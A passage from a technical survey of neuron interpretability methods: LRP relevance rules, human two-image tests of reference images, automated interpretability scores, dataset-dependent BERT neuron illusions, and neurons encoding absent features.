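A RelMax ranking can be only as good as the relevance scores behind it, and LRP is really a family of methods. In the two-neuron example, the basic rule gave the neurons 3 and −1. A common variant, the $z^+$ rule, counts only the positive contributions:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{\max(0,\, z_{ij})}{\sum_{i'} \max(0,\, z_{i'j})}\, R_j.$$

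The $z^+$ rule would give the first neuron 2 and the second 0. Both rules conserve relevance, but only the basic rule counts the second neuron against the output. Achtibat and colleagues use the $z^+$ rule in most of the convolutional layers, because the basic rule tends to produce noisy results in deep networks. In the fully connected layers near the output, they use the basic rule with a small number added to the denominator to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. In the first layer, they spread the relevance evenly over all inputs.

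*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) proves that each rule is the unique solution to an optimisation problem once a reference is fixed, meaning a set of numbers from the forward pass that determines the proportions. The theorem does not establish which reference, and therefore which rule, is correct, and it does not guarantee that the scores reflect what the network does. Two networks that compute the same function can also receive different LRP scores if they are written differently, so Achtibat and colleagues first merge batch normalisation into the neighbouring layers, which improves the explanations.

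The best evidence for their scores comes from switching filters off. For 250 random images that the network classified with more than 50% confidence, they ranked the 512 filters in VGG-16's last convolutional layer by relevance and set them to zero in that order. Removing only 14 filters reduced the confidence by 85% on average, and removing 20 reduced it by 95%. When they started with the least relevant filters, the confidence stayed above 15% of its starting value until only four filters were left. Filters with negative relevance explain part of this contrast, because they were removed first in the second test and removing them usually raises the confidence. Even so, LRP evidently identifies filters that matter to the classification.

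This experiment compares different filters on the same image, whereas RelMax compares different images for the same filter. The second comparison has a complication of its own. The relevances in a layer add up to the class score, so an image with a high score has more relevance to distribute. As a result, RelMax favours images that the network classifies confidently. Achtibat and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because it keeps out images that the network doesn't understand. It became a problem when they added ImageNet photographs to the probe dataset of the bird classifier to get more varied examples. The bird pictures still dominated the rankings. To correct for this, they divided each filter's relevance by the total for its layer, ignoring signs:

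$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R}{\sum_k |R_k|}.$$

Many more of the ImageNet photographs then reached the top, so this one choice considerably changed the reference samples.

Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, build normalisation into the definition of relevance. They treat relevance as a flow along every possible path through a network, where each path contains one neuron from each layer, and require the total to equal one. A neuron's relevance is the sum over the paths that run through it. This makes scores from different layers comparable, which they say earlier algorithms did not guarantee. They show that existing LRP methods fit the framework if one ignores constant scale factors. Ignoring a positive factor does not change the order of neurons for a single image, but the factor varies from image to image, so ignoring it can change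 which images come first in a RelMax ranking.

Even perfect relevance scores would show only what the network uses a neuron for, not what the neuron responds to. "Thin white strokes" is the better label for predicting whether filter 361 will activate on a new picture, since "written characters" would be wrong for spider webs. But "written characters" is probably more useful for explaining why the network recognised a whistle. If only the layers above filter 361 were retrained on photographs without watermarks, the filter would respond to any given picture as before, but its most relevant images might be quite different. Achtibat and colleagues recommend looking at both the most activating and the most relevant images.

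### Relevance in transformers

Most language models are transformers, and the basic rule does not cover everything they compute. A transformer's attention layers mix information from different tokens, in proportions that the model calculates for each text. They therefore multiply two activations, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies an activation by a fixed weight. They also contain a softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive proportions that add up to one. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions of LRP for transformers applied its rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the MLP blocks between them. That was a serious gap for studying neurons, because most of the neurons researchers study in language models are in the MLP blocks.

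Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, extended the method to the whole model. Where two activations multiply each other, their method gives half of the relevance to each. At the softmax it uses a linear approximation, the input times the gradient, and some relevance is lost there. In tests on the language models LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5 and on vision transformers, *AttnLRP* gave more faithful attributions than the alternatives. It is also cheap to compute. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes a closely related version as

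$$R(x) = x \odot \widetilde{\nabla}_x z,$$

where $z$ is the output to be explained, $\widetilde{\nabla}_x$ is a gradient with modified rules for attention, normalisation and nonlinear functions, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. One backward pass is enough for all the scores. Whether they are right is still a matter of debate. A natural check is to leave out one part of the input at a time and see how much the output changes, and *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) is about cases in which the two methods disagree.

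Recent comparisons of relevance with activation in language models have had purposes other than explaining single neurons. *Support or Magnitude?* (2026) ranks training examples to choose the most useful ones for a language model. It compares two measures based on the relevance of neurons with a ranking by activation. On Qwen2-1.5B, the measure of relevance magnitude had a rank correlation of 0.590 with the activation ranking. The other measure, which the paper calls relevance support, had a correlation of −0.345, so it tended to favour examples that the activation ranking placed low. The pattern was similar on a smaller Qwen2 model, but its strength differed on Llama-3.2-1B. Rankings by relevance can therefore differ greatly depending on how one combines the relevance of many neurons into a single score.

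Other researchers combine activation and relevance. *VITAL* (2025), a method for synthesising images that explain a neuron, chooses its real reference images by activation, keeping at most one patch from each photograph. It then adjusts the synthetic image until its activations in the rest of the network are distributed like those of the reference images. Because some of those activations come from irrelevant background, *VITAL* can weight each one by its LRP relevance to the neuron being explained. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers* (LXT), the software library for AttnLRP, suggests a different combination for language models, using relevance to identify the neurons that mattered for a prediction and then activation maximization to label them.

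## Testing people with a neuron's strongest and weakest images

Reference samples explain a neuron only if people can learn something from them. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to measure how well people can predict the activations of neurons in a network's middle layers. Most later experiments use a version of its test.

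### The two-image test

The right side of the screen shows a participant nine images that activate a neuron strongly, and the left side shows nine that activate it least. Two new photographs appear between them, one from near the top of the ranking and one from the bottom. The participant chooses the one they think also activates the neuron strongly, and rates their confidence from 1 to 3. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. Participants don't need to know what a neuron is, because the experimenters can describe the images on the right as a computer program's favourites.

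The neurons in this first study were whole channels, ranked by their average activation. Borowski and colleagues recorded the activations before the step that turns negative values into zero, so the images on the left had strongly negative activations. After that step, many images would have tied at zero, and the choice among them would have been arbitrary.

The two-image test can reveal misunderstandings that a simpler question, whether the reference images look clear, would miss. Somebody who has misunderstood a neuron may still find its images clear, but the mistake should lead to wrong choices in the test, at least if it matters for the photographs in question. Borowski and colleagues also collected ratings, which turned out to be a poor guide. They showed participants synthesised images for three channels and asked how intuitively these explained the photographs that activated the same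 channels, on a scale from −100 to 100. The answers varied enormously and averaged near zero, although people who used such images in the test did far better than chance.

However, people may choose the right image without being able to explain why. Several participants reported that their first gut feeling was the most reliable, and Borowski and colleagues admit they were often surprised that people had found the right image.

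### Photographs against synthesised images

The test was originally meant to evaluate synthesised images, with real photographs as a simple baseline. Ten people who knew about convolutional networks judged 45 channels of GoogLeNet, the network for which researchers had developed much of the synthesis technique. They chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthesised reference images and in 92% with photographs. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to chance. When they answered correctly, they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthesised images.

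A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, gave similar results. Thirteen of the participants had no background in the field, and they did about as well as the experts. Photographs were better in every format:

| Reference images shown | Photographs | Synthesised images |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | 73% | 64% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest | 91% | 72% |

Photographs may have an unfair advantage as explanations when the two test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network handles real inputs, and that advocates of synthesised images claim they show more precisely what a neuron is sensitive to. The synthesised images activated the channels about ten times as strongly as any of the photographs did, so they illustrate a range of activation that real inputs don't reach. Stopping the synthesis when the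 images reached the photographs' activation level didn't help, because they then showed hardly anything recognisable.

The two-image test can't show whether synthesised images isolate the cause of a neuron's response, which is the main argument for using them. If a neuron responds to dogs' eyes, the photographs that activate it most will also contain dogs' faces, so a participant who wrongly thinks it responds to faces will still choose correctly.

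Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore changed the task. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the channel more strongly. For example, someone who knows that a channel responds to eyes should choose the copy in which the eyes are visible.

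Four groups of 50 crowd workers each saw a different kind of reference image, and a fifth group of 50 saw none. Workers chose correctly in 68% of trials with synthesised images, and in 66 to 67% with photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthesised images, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. The group without reference images chose correctly in 60% of trials. Having reference images made a statistically significant difference, but there was no statistically significant difference between the kinds.

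People can score 60% without references because the photographs contain clues. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered gives 63%, as does always choosing the copy in which the square hides the less varied region. With reference images, people scored only about four or five percentage points higher than these rules of thumb. The two first authors also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

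The task may partly explain the poor results, since a large square often covers more than the one detail that matters, and participants did better when the two copies differed more in activation. Accuracy also varied widely between channels. One that apparently responded to yellow and black was easy, while accuracy on another was clearly below chance. But synthesised images had no advantage, even though this test in particular should have favoured them if they really isolated causes.

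### Larger networks and an automated test

Image networks have become much larger and more accurate since GoogLeNet. A larger network might have clearer neurons, because it has more of them and can use each for a single concept. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this with nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). The smallest was GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest had 89 million. Most had learned from about a million ImageNet photographs, but two had learned from 400 million images with captions. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks, and about 30 people judged each neuron.

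With photographs as references, people's accuracy was about 80% for all nine networks. They did no better on larger networks or those trained on more data, and did slightly worse on two of the most modern designs than on GoogLeNet. Photographs were again more useful than synthesised images for every network for which the researchers prepared both. The networks' own accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, with no visible connection to how well people understood their neurons from photographs.

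Such experiments are expensive. Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 neurons would have cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a measure of how similar two images look that its developers had tuned to human judgements. Let $E^{+}$ be the strongly activating reference images, $E^{-}$ the weakly activating ones, and $s(q, E)$ the average similarity between a test image $q$ and the images in a set $E$. The first step is to calculate how much closer the test image is to the strong set than to the weak one:

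$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^{+}) - s(q, E^{-}).$$

If $q^{+}$ is the test image with the high activation and $q^{-}$ the one with the low activation, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^{+}) - \Delta(q^{-})]\big).$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and turns zero into 0.5. The constant $\alpha$ controls how quickly the probability moves away from 0.5 and is the only value the researchers fitted to human answers. The neuron's score is the average of $p$ over 20 trials.

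The score closely matches human results. Its correlation with people's accuracy was 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across single neurons. Even a perfect measure could have reached only about 0.82 across single neurons, because each neuron's human score is a noisy estimate from about 30 answers. The researchers also used the score to pick the 42 best and 42 worst untested neurons in each of two networks. When 236 new participants took the test, they did much better than usual on the best neurons and much worse on the worst.

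It then became possible to score more than 70 million neurons in 835 networks. Network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet's the highest. With so many networks, a negative relationship with accuracy appeared. Better classifiers tended to have less interpretable neurons, with a correlation of roughly −0.55. When a single network was trained, its score rose steeply in the first pass through the training data and then slowly declined as the network became more accurate. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training first produces detectors for colours and simple shapes and later replaces them with more complicated ones.

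The same network scored above chance before training, when its weights were still random. Its neurons apparently responded mainly to colour, so their strongest images looked alike. Szegedy and colleagues similarly found that the top images for random directions looked consistent. A high score therefore shows that a neuron's strongest images resemble one another and differ from its weakest, but not that the neuron represents anything the network has learned.

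### Neurons against dictionary elements

If polysemantic neurons are hard to understand, people should do better with learned directions that each stand for a single pattern. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues tested this in three experiments in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024), which was published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. They recruited 481 people and analysed the answers of the 392 who passed their checks.

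They found the directions with non-negative matrix factorisation, an older relative of the sparse autoencoder. It begins with a table $A$ that has one row per image and one column per neuron in a layer, and looks for two smaller tables whose product comes as close to it as possible:

$$A \approx Z D^{\top}, \qquad Z \ge 0,\ D \ge 0.$$

Each column of $D$ is a dictionary element, a fixed mixture of neurons. $Z$ records how strongly each element is present in each image. Because no entry can be negative, elements add together and cannot cancel each other out. This suits layers whose activations are never negative, and Colin and colleagues consider the method more stable than sparse autoencoders.

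They paired each neuron with one dictionary element, making 80 pairs for each network. To choose the element, they took the 300 photographs that activated the neuron most, learned ten elements from the whole layer's activations, and kept the one that was most often the strongest of the ten. They then chose reference images for the neuron and the element from the same 2,900 photographs. Each participant judged either 40 neurons or 40 elements.

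Experiment I used the ordinary two-image test with ResNet50. While examining its trials, Colin and colleagues noticed a shortcut. In one trial, the weakly activating images all showed monkeys, so participants could easily infer that the neuron did not respond to monkeys and reject the test image that had one, even though it was hard to say what the strongly activating images had in common. For Experiment II, they therefore chose new weakly activating images from the same ImageNet categories as the strongly activating ones, searching among the 400 photographs that activated the neuron or element least. Where there were too few, they used broader categories. Experiment III repeated this with VGG16.

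| Experiment | Network | Weakly activating images | Neurons | Dictionary elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | Any category | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II | ResNet50 | Matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III | VGG16 | Matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People were significantly more accurate with dictionary elements than with neurons in all three experiments, and in ResNet50 the gap nearly doubled once the shortcut was harder to use. Accuracy with dictionary elements also rose towards the later layers of both networks, while accuracy with neurons showed no reliable trend. Colin and colleagues also estimated how sensitive the networks' outputs were to each element and neuron. Elements mattered about as much as neurons in ResNet50 and slightly more in VGG16, so the elements were not clearer merely because they were unimportant to the network.

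People did equally well on ResNet50 and VGG16 when tested with neurons, but significantly better on ResNet50 when tested with dictionary elements. Colin and colleagues attribute this to superposition, in which a network represents more patterns than it has neurons and spreads each pattern over several of them. They measured how concentrated the elements were on a scale from 0 (spread evenly over all neurons) to 1 (a single neuron), and the average was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. Testing single neurons would therefore make ResNet50 look less interpretable than it is.

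The design gives the dictionary elements some advantage. If a neuron responds to three patterns, its reference images may show all three, while the paired element is supposed to isolate the most common one. The other two patterns go untested, so the experiments don't establish that a complete set of elements would explain the neuron better. The experiments also cover only two networks. Zimmermann and colleagues used their automated score to compare an image network's neurons with the features of two kinds of sparse autoencoder and found no systematic difference, although they describe that analysis as exploratory.

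### Choosing correctly without understanding the neuron

Colin and colleagues believe that their matched categories removed only part of the shortcut. Four of them later measured how much it can contribute. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ordinary test with neurons from two of the nine networks, but replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the ranking (position 25,000 of 50,000). These contain almost no information about what activates a neuron, so accuracy should have fallen to 50%. It was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

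The automated score has the same weakness. Suppose the strongly activating test image has an average similarity of 0.4 to each set of reference images, so its $\Delta$ is 0. If the other test image has an average similarity of 0.3 to the strong set and 0.7 to the weak set, its $\Delta$ is −0.4. The difference is 0.4, so the formula predicts a correct choice purely by elimination.

The shortcut helps more with some networks than with others, so it can distort comparisons between them. In the 2023 study, people scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32. ResNet-50's score is 23 points above its new baseline, while ViT-B/32's is more than 26 points above its own, which reverses their order. Subtracting the baseline may not be the right correction, because people who understand a neuron don't need the shortcut. But a three-point difference in the original test means very little.

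Colin and colleagues propose two tasks that participants can't solve by eliminating options. In one, participants study a feature's reference images and then click on the place in a new photograph where they think it is active. In the other, they describe the feature in words. The researchers used these tasks to compare sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers. The features of DINOv2, a widely used general-purpose model, came last in the clicking task and produced the least agreement between people's descriptions. Yet participants were more confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features than in those of any other model's, which is another reason not to rely on whether an explanation seems clear. However, the clicking task doesn't test whether participants can tell if a feature is present, because they know it is somewhere in the photograph.

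A more serious limitation of the two-image test is that it normally uses test images from the two ends of the ranking, which are the easiest to tell apart. Borowski and colleagues chose these images to find out how well people could do under the best conditions. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues tried less extreme test images on two networks, with the same reference images. They first took test images from the 99th percentile of a neuron's activations. Such an image activates the neuron more strongly than 99% of photographs, but in a collection of 1.28 million, about 12,800 others activate it more. This small change reduced accuracy sharply with photographs as references, and almost to chance with synthesised images. With photographs, accuracy fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The neurons that people understood best in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood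 best in the harder versions.

The harder versions of the test might be unfair if a neuron's strongest activations come from one concept and its weaker ones from another, since the reference images would illustrate the wrong concept. Zimmermann and colleagues checked the distributions of activations and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no separate group of very high values. They conclude that the reference images and the harder test images should show the same kind of behaviour. But two concepts with overlapping ranges of activation can also produce a single smooth peak, so the conclusion doesn't quite follow. If the concept does change, the strongest images are an even worse guide to moderate activations.

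People can easily pass the easy version of the test with a wrong idea of what the neuron responds to. Someone who thinks the neuron for grass near animals responds to any grass would choose correctly whenever the strong test image shows a grazing animal and the weak one shows, for example, a kitchen. An image of an empty lawn could reveal the mistake, but the test is unlikely to include one unless empty lawns are among the images that activate the neuron least.

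## BERT neurons whose top sentences change with the dataset

The examples that activate a neuron most may depend as much on the probe dataset as on the neuron. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) used one dataset to find clear meanings for many neurons in BERT, a language model from 2018. When they tried to confirm these interpretations on another dataset, many of the meanings disappeared.

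The main example is neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated it most were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Among passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with a date and described an event, such as talks about a football stadium or an air battle in 1940. In novels, they described people taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of briefcases and pockets. A researcher who saw only one of these lists, whichever it was, could have come up with a label for the neuron.

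### Judging the top sentences

Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, taken from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages used for question answering, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the last layer's output for a marker token that BERT places at the start of the text. This output is a list of 768 numbers. They treated each position in the list as a neuron, so their neurons are not MLP neurons.

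They also ranked sentences by random directions, as Szegedy and colleagues had done with images, and drew some sets of sentences at random. Two annotators judged whether at least three sentences in each set of ten shared a property, such as a topic, a phrase or a formal feature like length. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were top-ranked or random.

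| Ten sentences from | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Average number of sentences fitting the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Random draws | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.05 |

The patterns in the top sentences were therefore mostly real, but random directions produced them as often as neurons did. This is better evidence for Szegedy and colleagues' objection than they had, at least for this kind of neuron.

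The paper reports that a neuron had on average 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. This average probably comes from few neurons, since only five to eight of the 25 sets come from each dataset. The paper doesn't report how often a pattern from one dataset was missing in another.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested this without annotators. They sorted each dataset's sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. In any single dataset, 23–30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. The paper's figures imply that a trend found in one dataset was missing or reversed in a second 53–78% of the time. Only 1.9% of neuron-word pairs showed a trend in all four datasets. That is still more than the roughly 0.5% expected if the datasets' trends were unrelated,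 so some neurons do seem to track something general. The words involved were mostly very common ones, such as "can", "is" and "was".

### Three explanations

Bolukbasi and colleagues' first explanation is that the datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space. A simple linear classifier could identify a sentence's dataset with high accuracy. Suppose the space has two coordinates, and the first is a neuron's activation. Questions about songs are at (0.6, 0.9) and other questions at (0.2, 0.8), while sentences about pockets are at (0.6, −0.7) and other sentences from the novels at (0.1, −0.9). The neuron's top sentences are about songs in one dataset and pockets in the other, although the two groups are far apart in the space.

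Bolukbasi and colleagues explain why these patterns appear at all by pointing to the way BERT places similar sentences close together. The ten sentences that lie furthest in some direction often come from the same cluster, so they resemble one another even if the direction has no meaning. The researchers call a concept local if it forms such a cluster, and global if it becomes more common along a direction from any starting point. Dataset-level concepts fall in between, because their direction is meaningful only in the region that one dataset occupies.

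If clusters produce the patterns, a neuron's top sentences should be about as similar to one another as each is to its nearest neighbours. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured the overlap between these two distributions of similarity, where 1 means identical. The average overlap was 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for directions without one. The difference is statistically significant, but both values are so low that it is hard to say how much of the effect clusters explain.

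Unusual sentences also had a large influence. On Quora, the 1% of questions furthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Dr. Dre lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most distant 1% or even 10%.

The last explanation is that people see patterns that aren't there. One annotator reported an average of 0.56 patterns per direction, and another reported 1.6. But imagined patterns can't be the main cause, because the annotators rarely agreed on a pattern in random sentences.

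### Evidence from later models

Image networks have a similar problem. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) used Network Dissection to label the same neurons with two photo datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. Of the 123 neurons that were strongly activated in both, 69 received very different labels. Only seven of those 69 passed the usual threshold for both concepts, so neurons with two clear meanings account for few of the changes.

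The evidence from newer language models is mixed. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that promote a particular next token may not be subject to the illusion, because their role is tied to that token in any context. Its top prompts for each neuron came from at least two parts of the Pile, a large collection of varied texts. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron activates most strongly in only one kind of text.

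The choice of dataset also affects which sparse autoencoder features can be described. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) found that 15% of the features in one large autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B never activated in 10 million tokens of web text, compared with 1% in text closer to the training data. Feature descriptions scored about equally well whether or not the examples came from the autoencoder's own training data, though the individual descriptions may still have differed.

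Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 that detect whether a question can be answered. Features that worked on one dataset transferred inconsistently to others. Classifiers trained directly on the model's activations also varied widely in how well they transferred, so the difficulty isn't specific to sparse autoencoders.

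### How much of a neuron's effect comes from its top images

Even with a perfectly representative dataset, it would still be unclear how much the top-ranked examples matter. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) measured this for ResNet-50 by setting one channel at a time to zero and recording how the network's output changed on ImageNet's validation images.

Let $f(x)$ be the network's output for image $x$, $f_{\sim k}(x)$ its output without neuron $k$, $h$ the function that picks the most probable class, and $y$ the correct class. The loss $L$ is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The neuron's effects on accuracy and loss for one image, as shares of the network's totals, are

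$$\Delta \mathrm{Acc}_k(x,y) = \frac{[h(f(x)) = y] - [h(f_{\sim k}(x)) = y]}{\sum_j [h(f(x_j)) = y_j]}, \qquad \Delta L_k(x,y) = \frac{L(f(x),y) - L(f_{\sim k}(x),y)}{\sum_j L(f(x_j),y_j)}.$$

The neuron's impact combines them, so that a positive value means the neuron helped:

$$I_k(x,y) = \frac{\Delta \mathrm{Acc}_k(x,y) - \Delta L_k(x,y)}{2}.$$

Now sort the $n$ images in the dataset by activation, highest first, and write $I_{k,r}$ for the neuron's impact on the image in place $r$. Top impact is the share of the total impact, ignoring signs, that comes from the first fraction $\beta$ of the images:

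$$\text{top impact} = \frac{|I_{k,1}| + |I_{k,2}| + \dots + |I_{k,\beta n}|}{|I_{k,1}| + |I_{k,2}| + \dots + |I_{k,n}|}.$$

If four ranked images had impacts of 4, −1, 3 and 2, the top quarter would account for 4/10, or 40%. If every image mattered equally, top impact would simply equal $\beta$. These are the averages for ResNet-50:

| Top images | Share of dataset | First layer | Last block | All neurons |
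|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.054% | 0.319% | 0.258% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.319% | 2.007% | 1.522% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 2.743% | 13.59% | 10.22% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 12.42% | 39.38% | 31.42% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 55.23% | 84.55% | 77.46% |

Each of the top 15 images had more than eight times the impact of an average image, but together they accounted for only about a quarter of one percent of the total impact. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* bases each label on 15 images.

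Such labels can be accurate despite the low percentage, as long as the neuron's weaker activations have the same meaning as its strongest ones. If a neuron responded to birds throughout its range, for example, 15 pictures of birds would be enough to describe it, however little those pictures contributed.

### Weaker activations with other meanings

A neuron's strong and moderate activations sometimes reflect different behaviour. Oikarinen and Weng found that neuron 136 in ResNet-50's last block responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dogs and similar animals at lower ones. The neighbouring neuron 140 responds to birds at all levels, although the kind of bird changes. Neuron 136 is evidently an exception to an earlier argument by Zimmermann and colleagues that strong and moderate activations should reflect the same behaviour because activations are smoothly distributed.

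*CLIP-Dissect* (2022), an automatic labelling method for image networks, has a similar limitation. Its labels fitted the top 0.1% of images quite well, but the top 1% and 5% began to include concepts only slightly related to the label. Colour labels kept fitting further down the ranking than object labels did. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because a dataset may contain too few pictures of a rare object to fill the top 1%.

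La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided each neuron's activations into five ranges and labelled each range separately. Their main example was the last layer of ResNet18. In 93% of the neurons they checked, the lowest range got only generic labels, such as "black or blue or grey", which the method also gave to untrained networks. In the higher ranges, the labels often became more specific. One neuron responded to streets in increasingly narrow contexts, but another responded to windmills, then closets, then amusement parks.

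La Rosa and colleagues counted about 85% of 128 neurons as responding to unrelated concepts somewhere in their activation range. An earlier study that looked only at the highest activations found 31%. La Rosa and colleagues warn that these judgements are subjective. Five labels also offer more chances for a mismatch than one, so the increase partly reflects how they counted.

In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) compared the activations of language model neurons on texts with known topics. For neurons strongly associated with a concept, the activations for each topic usually formed a bell curve with its own average, and the curves overlapped little. In Llama-3.2-3B, neuron 2587 had business news near the middle of its range, technology towards the top, and world news and sport towards the bottom. Topics changed gradually along the range; the "technology" examples,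 for instance, included the sales figures of the software company Oracle. In early layers, the curves overlapped much more.

Haider and colleagues then tried to remove a single concept from models. They assigned each concept the range $[\mu - \tau\sigma,\ \mu + \tau\sigma]$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the neuron's activations for that concept and $\tau$ sets the width. Interfering only with activations inside the range damaged other concepts less than switching off whole neurons did, by up to 25 percentage points across models and up to 14 in Llama. This is better evidence than the examples alone because it shows that the ranges affect the model's behavior.

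### Neurons that respond to an absence

A neuron can also have a high activation because something is missing. In March 2026, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, defined this as an encoded absence. Neuron $j$ encodes the absence of a concept in the context of an image $x$ if adding the concept lowers its activation:

$$f_j([x, C = 1]) < f_j([x, C = 0]),$$

where $C$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is not.

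For a concept to suppress a neuron, a network needs only a negative weight from another neuron that detects the concept, and something else that supplies a positive activation. Hesse and colleagues built a small example from a model of how flies see motion, in which one output adds movement to the right and subtracts movement to the left. Its top sample shows something moving right, but only its least activating sample reveals that movement to the left suppresses it.

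To look for the same effect in ImageNet networks, they took the 100 images that most activated each channel in the last layer and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each image. The patch was either random or came from the image regions that activated the channel most or least. The table gives the average activation afterwards, except for the transformer ViT-B/16, where it uses the lowest activation at any position.

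| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

The least activating patches lowered the activation significantly more than random ones for all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in ViT-B/16. The effect was weaker in ResNet-50's middle layers. Patches based on the "and not" part of compositional labels had no more effect than random patches, so a label such as "water and not blue" does not necessarily mean that blue suppresses the neuron.

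The result is less surprising than the counts suggest, because Hesse and colleagues chose the patches that produced the lowest activations, and any channel with some negative weights is likely to meet the definition. The more interesting finding is that channels important for one class were often suppressed by features of a similar class. For example, one channel responded to Border Collies and was suppressed by features of Leonbergers, another dog breed. These examples are hand-picked, but they suggest that networks use the absence of features to distinguish classes that look alike.

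The absence of features also influenced the network's decisions. Hesse and colleagues took eight of the patches that least activate an image's most important channel and pasted them along the image's border. This changed ResNet-50's classification in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. Much of that effect could come from the patches adding evidence for another class. When the patches could only lower activations, the rates were 8.2% for the least activating patches and 3.5% for random ones.

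Another experiment involved skin lesions, for which Achtibat and colleagues had found a network using plasters as evidence that a mole was harmless. Hesse and colleagues trained a network on photographs in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch, and penalised it for using the patch as evidence for "benign". The network then learned to treat a missing patch as evidence for "malignant". On test photographs with patches only beside malignant lesions, it was right 41% of the time. Penalising it for using the missing patch as well raised this to 59%.

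### Remedies and their costs

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. *NeuronScope* (2026), a system for describing neurons with several meanings, combines strongly activating texts from chatbot conversations and from the web. Each additional dataset has to be run through the model, and combining datasets into one ranking can leave some of them out. In BERT, the activations of the top ten sentences from two datasets overlapped in only 38% of comparisons. In the other 62%, a combined top ten would have come entirely from one dataset. Separate lists avoid this, but someone has to read them all and decide what they have in common.

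Samples from a neuron's whole range of activations can reveal meanings that don't appear in its top samples. They also make the neuron harder to summarise, and Paulo and colleagues found that the resulting descriptions could be too broad to be useful. La Rosa and colleagues give each neuron five labels, which together can contain 15 concepts. Oikarinen and Weng consider this hard to understand and prefer a weighted sum of a few concepts. People can also alter a network so that its top samples are misleading, and Oikarinen and Weng hope that explanations covering the whole range will be harder to manipulate.

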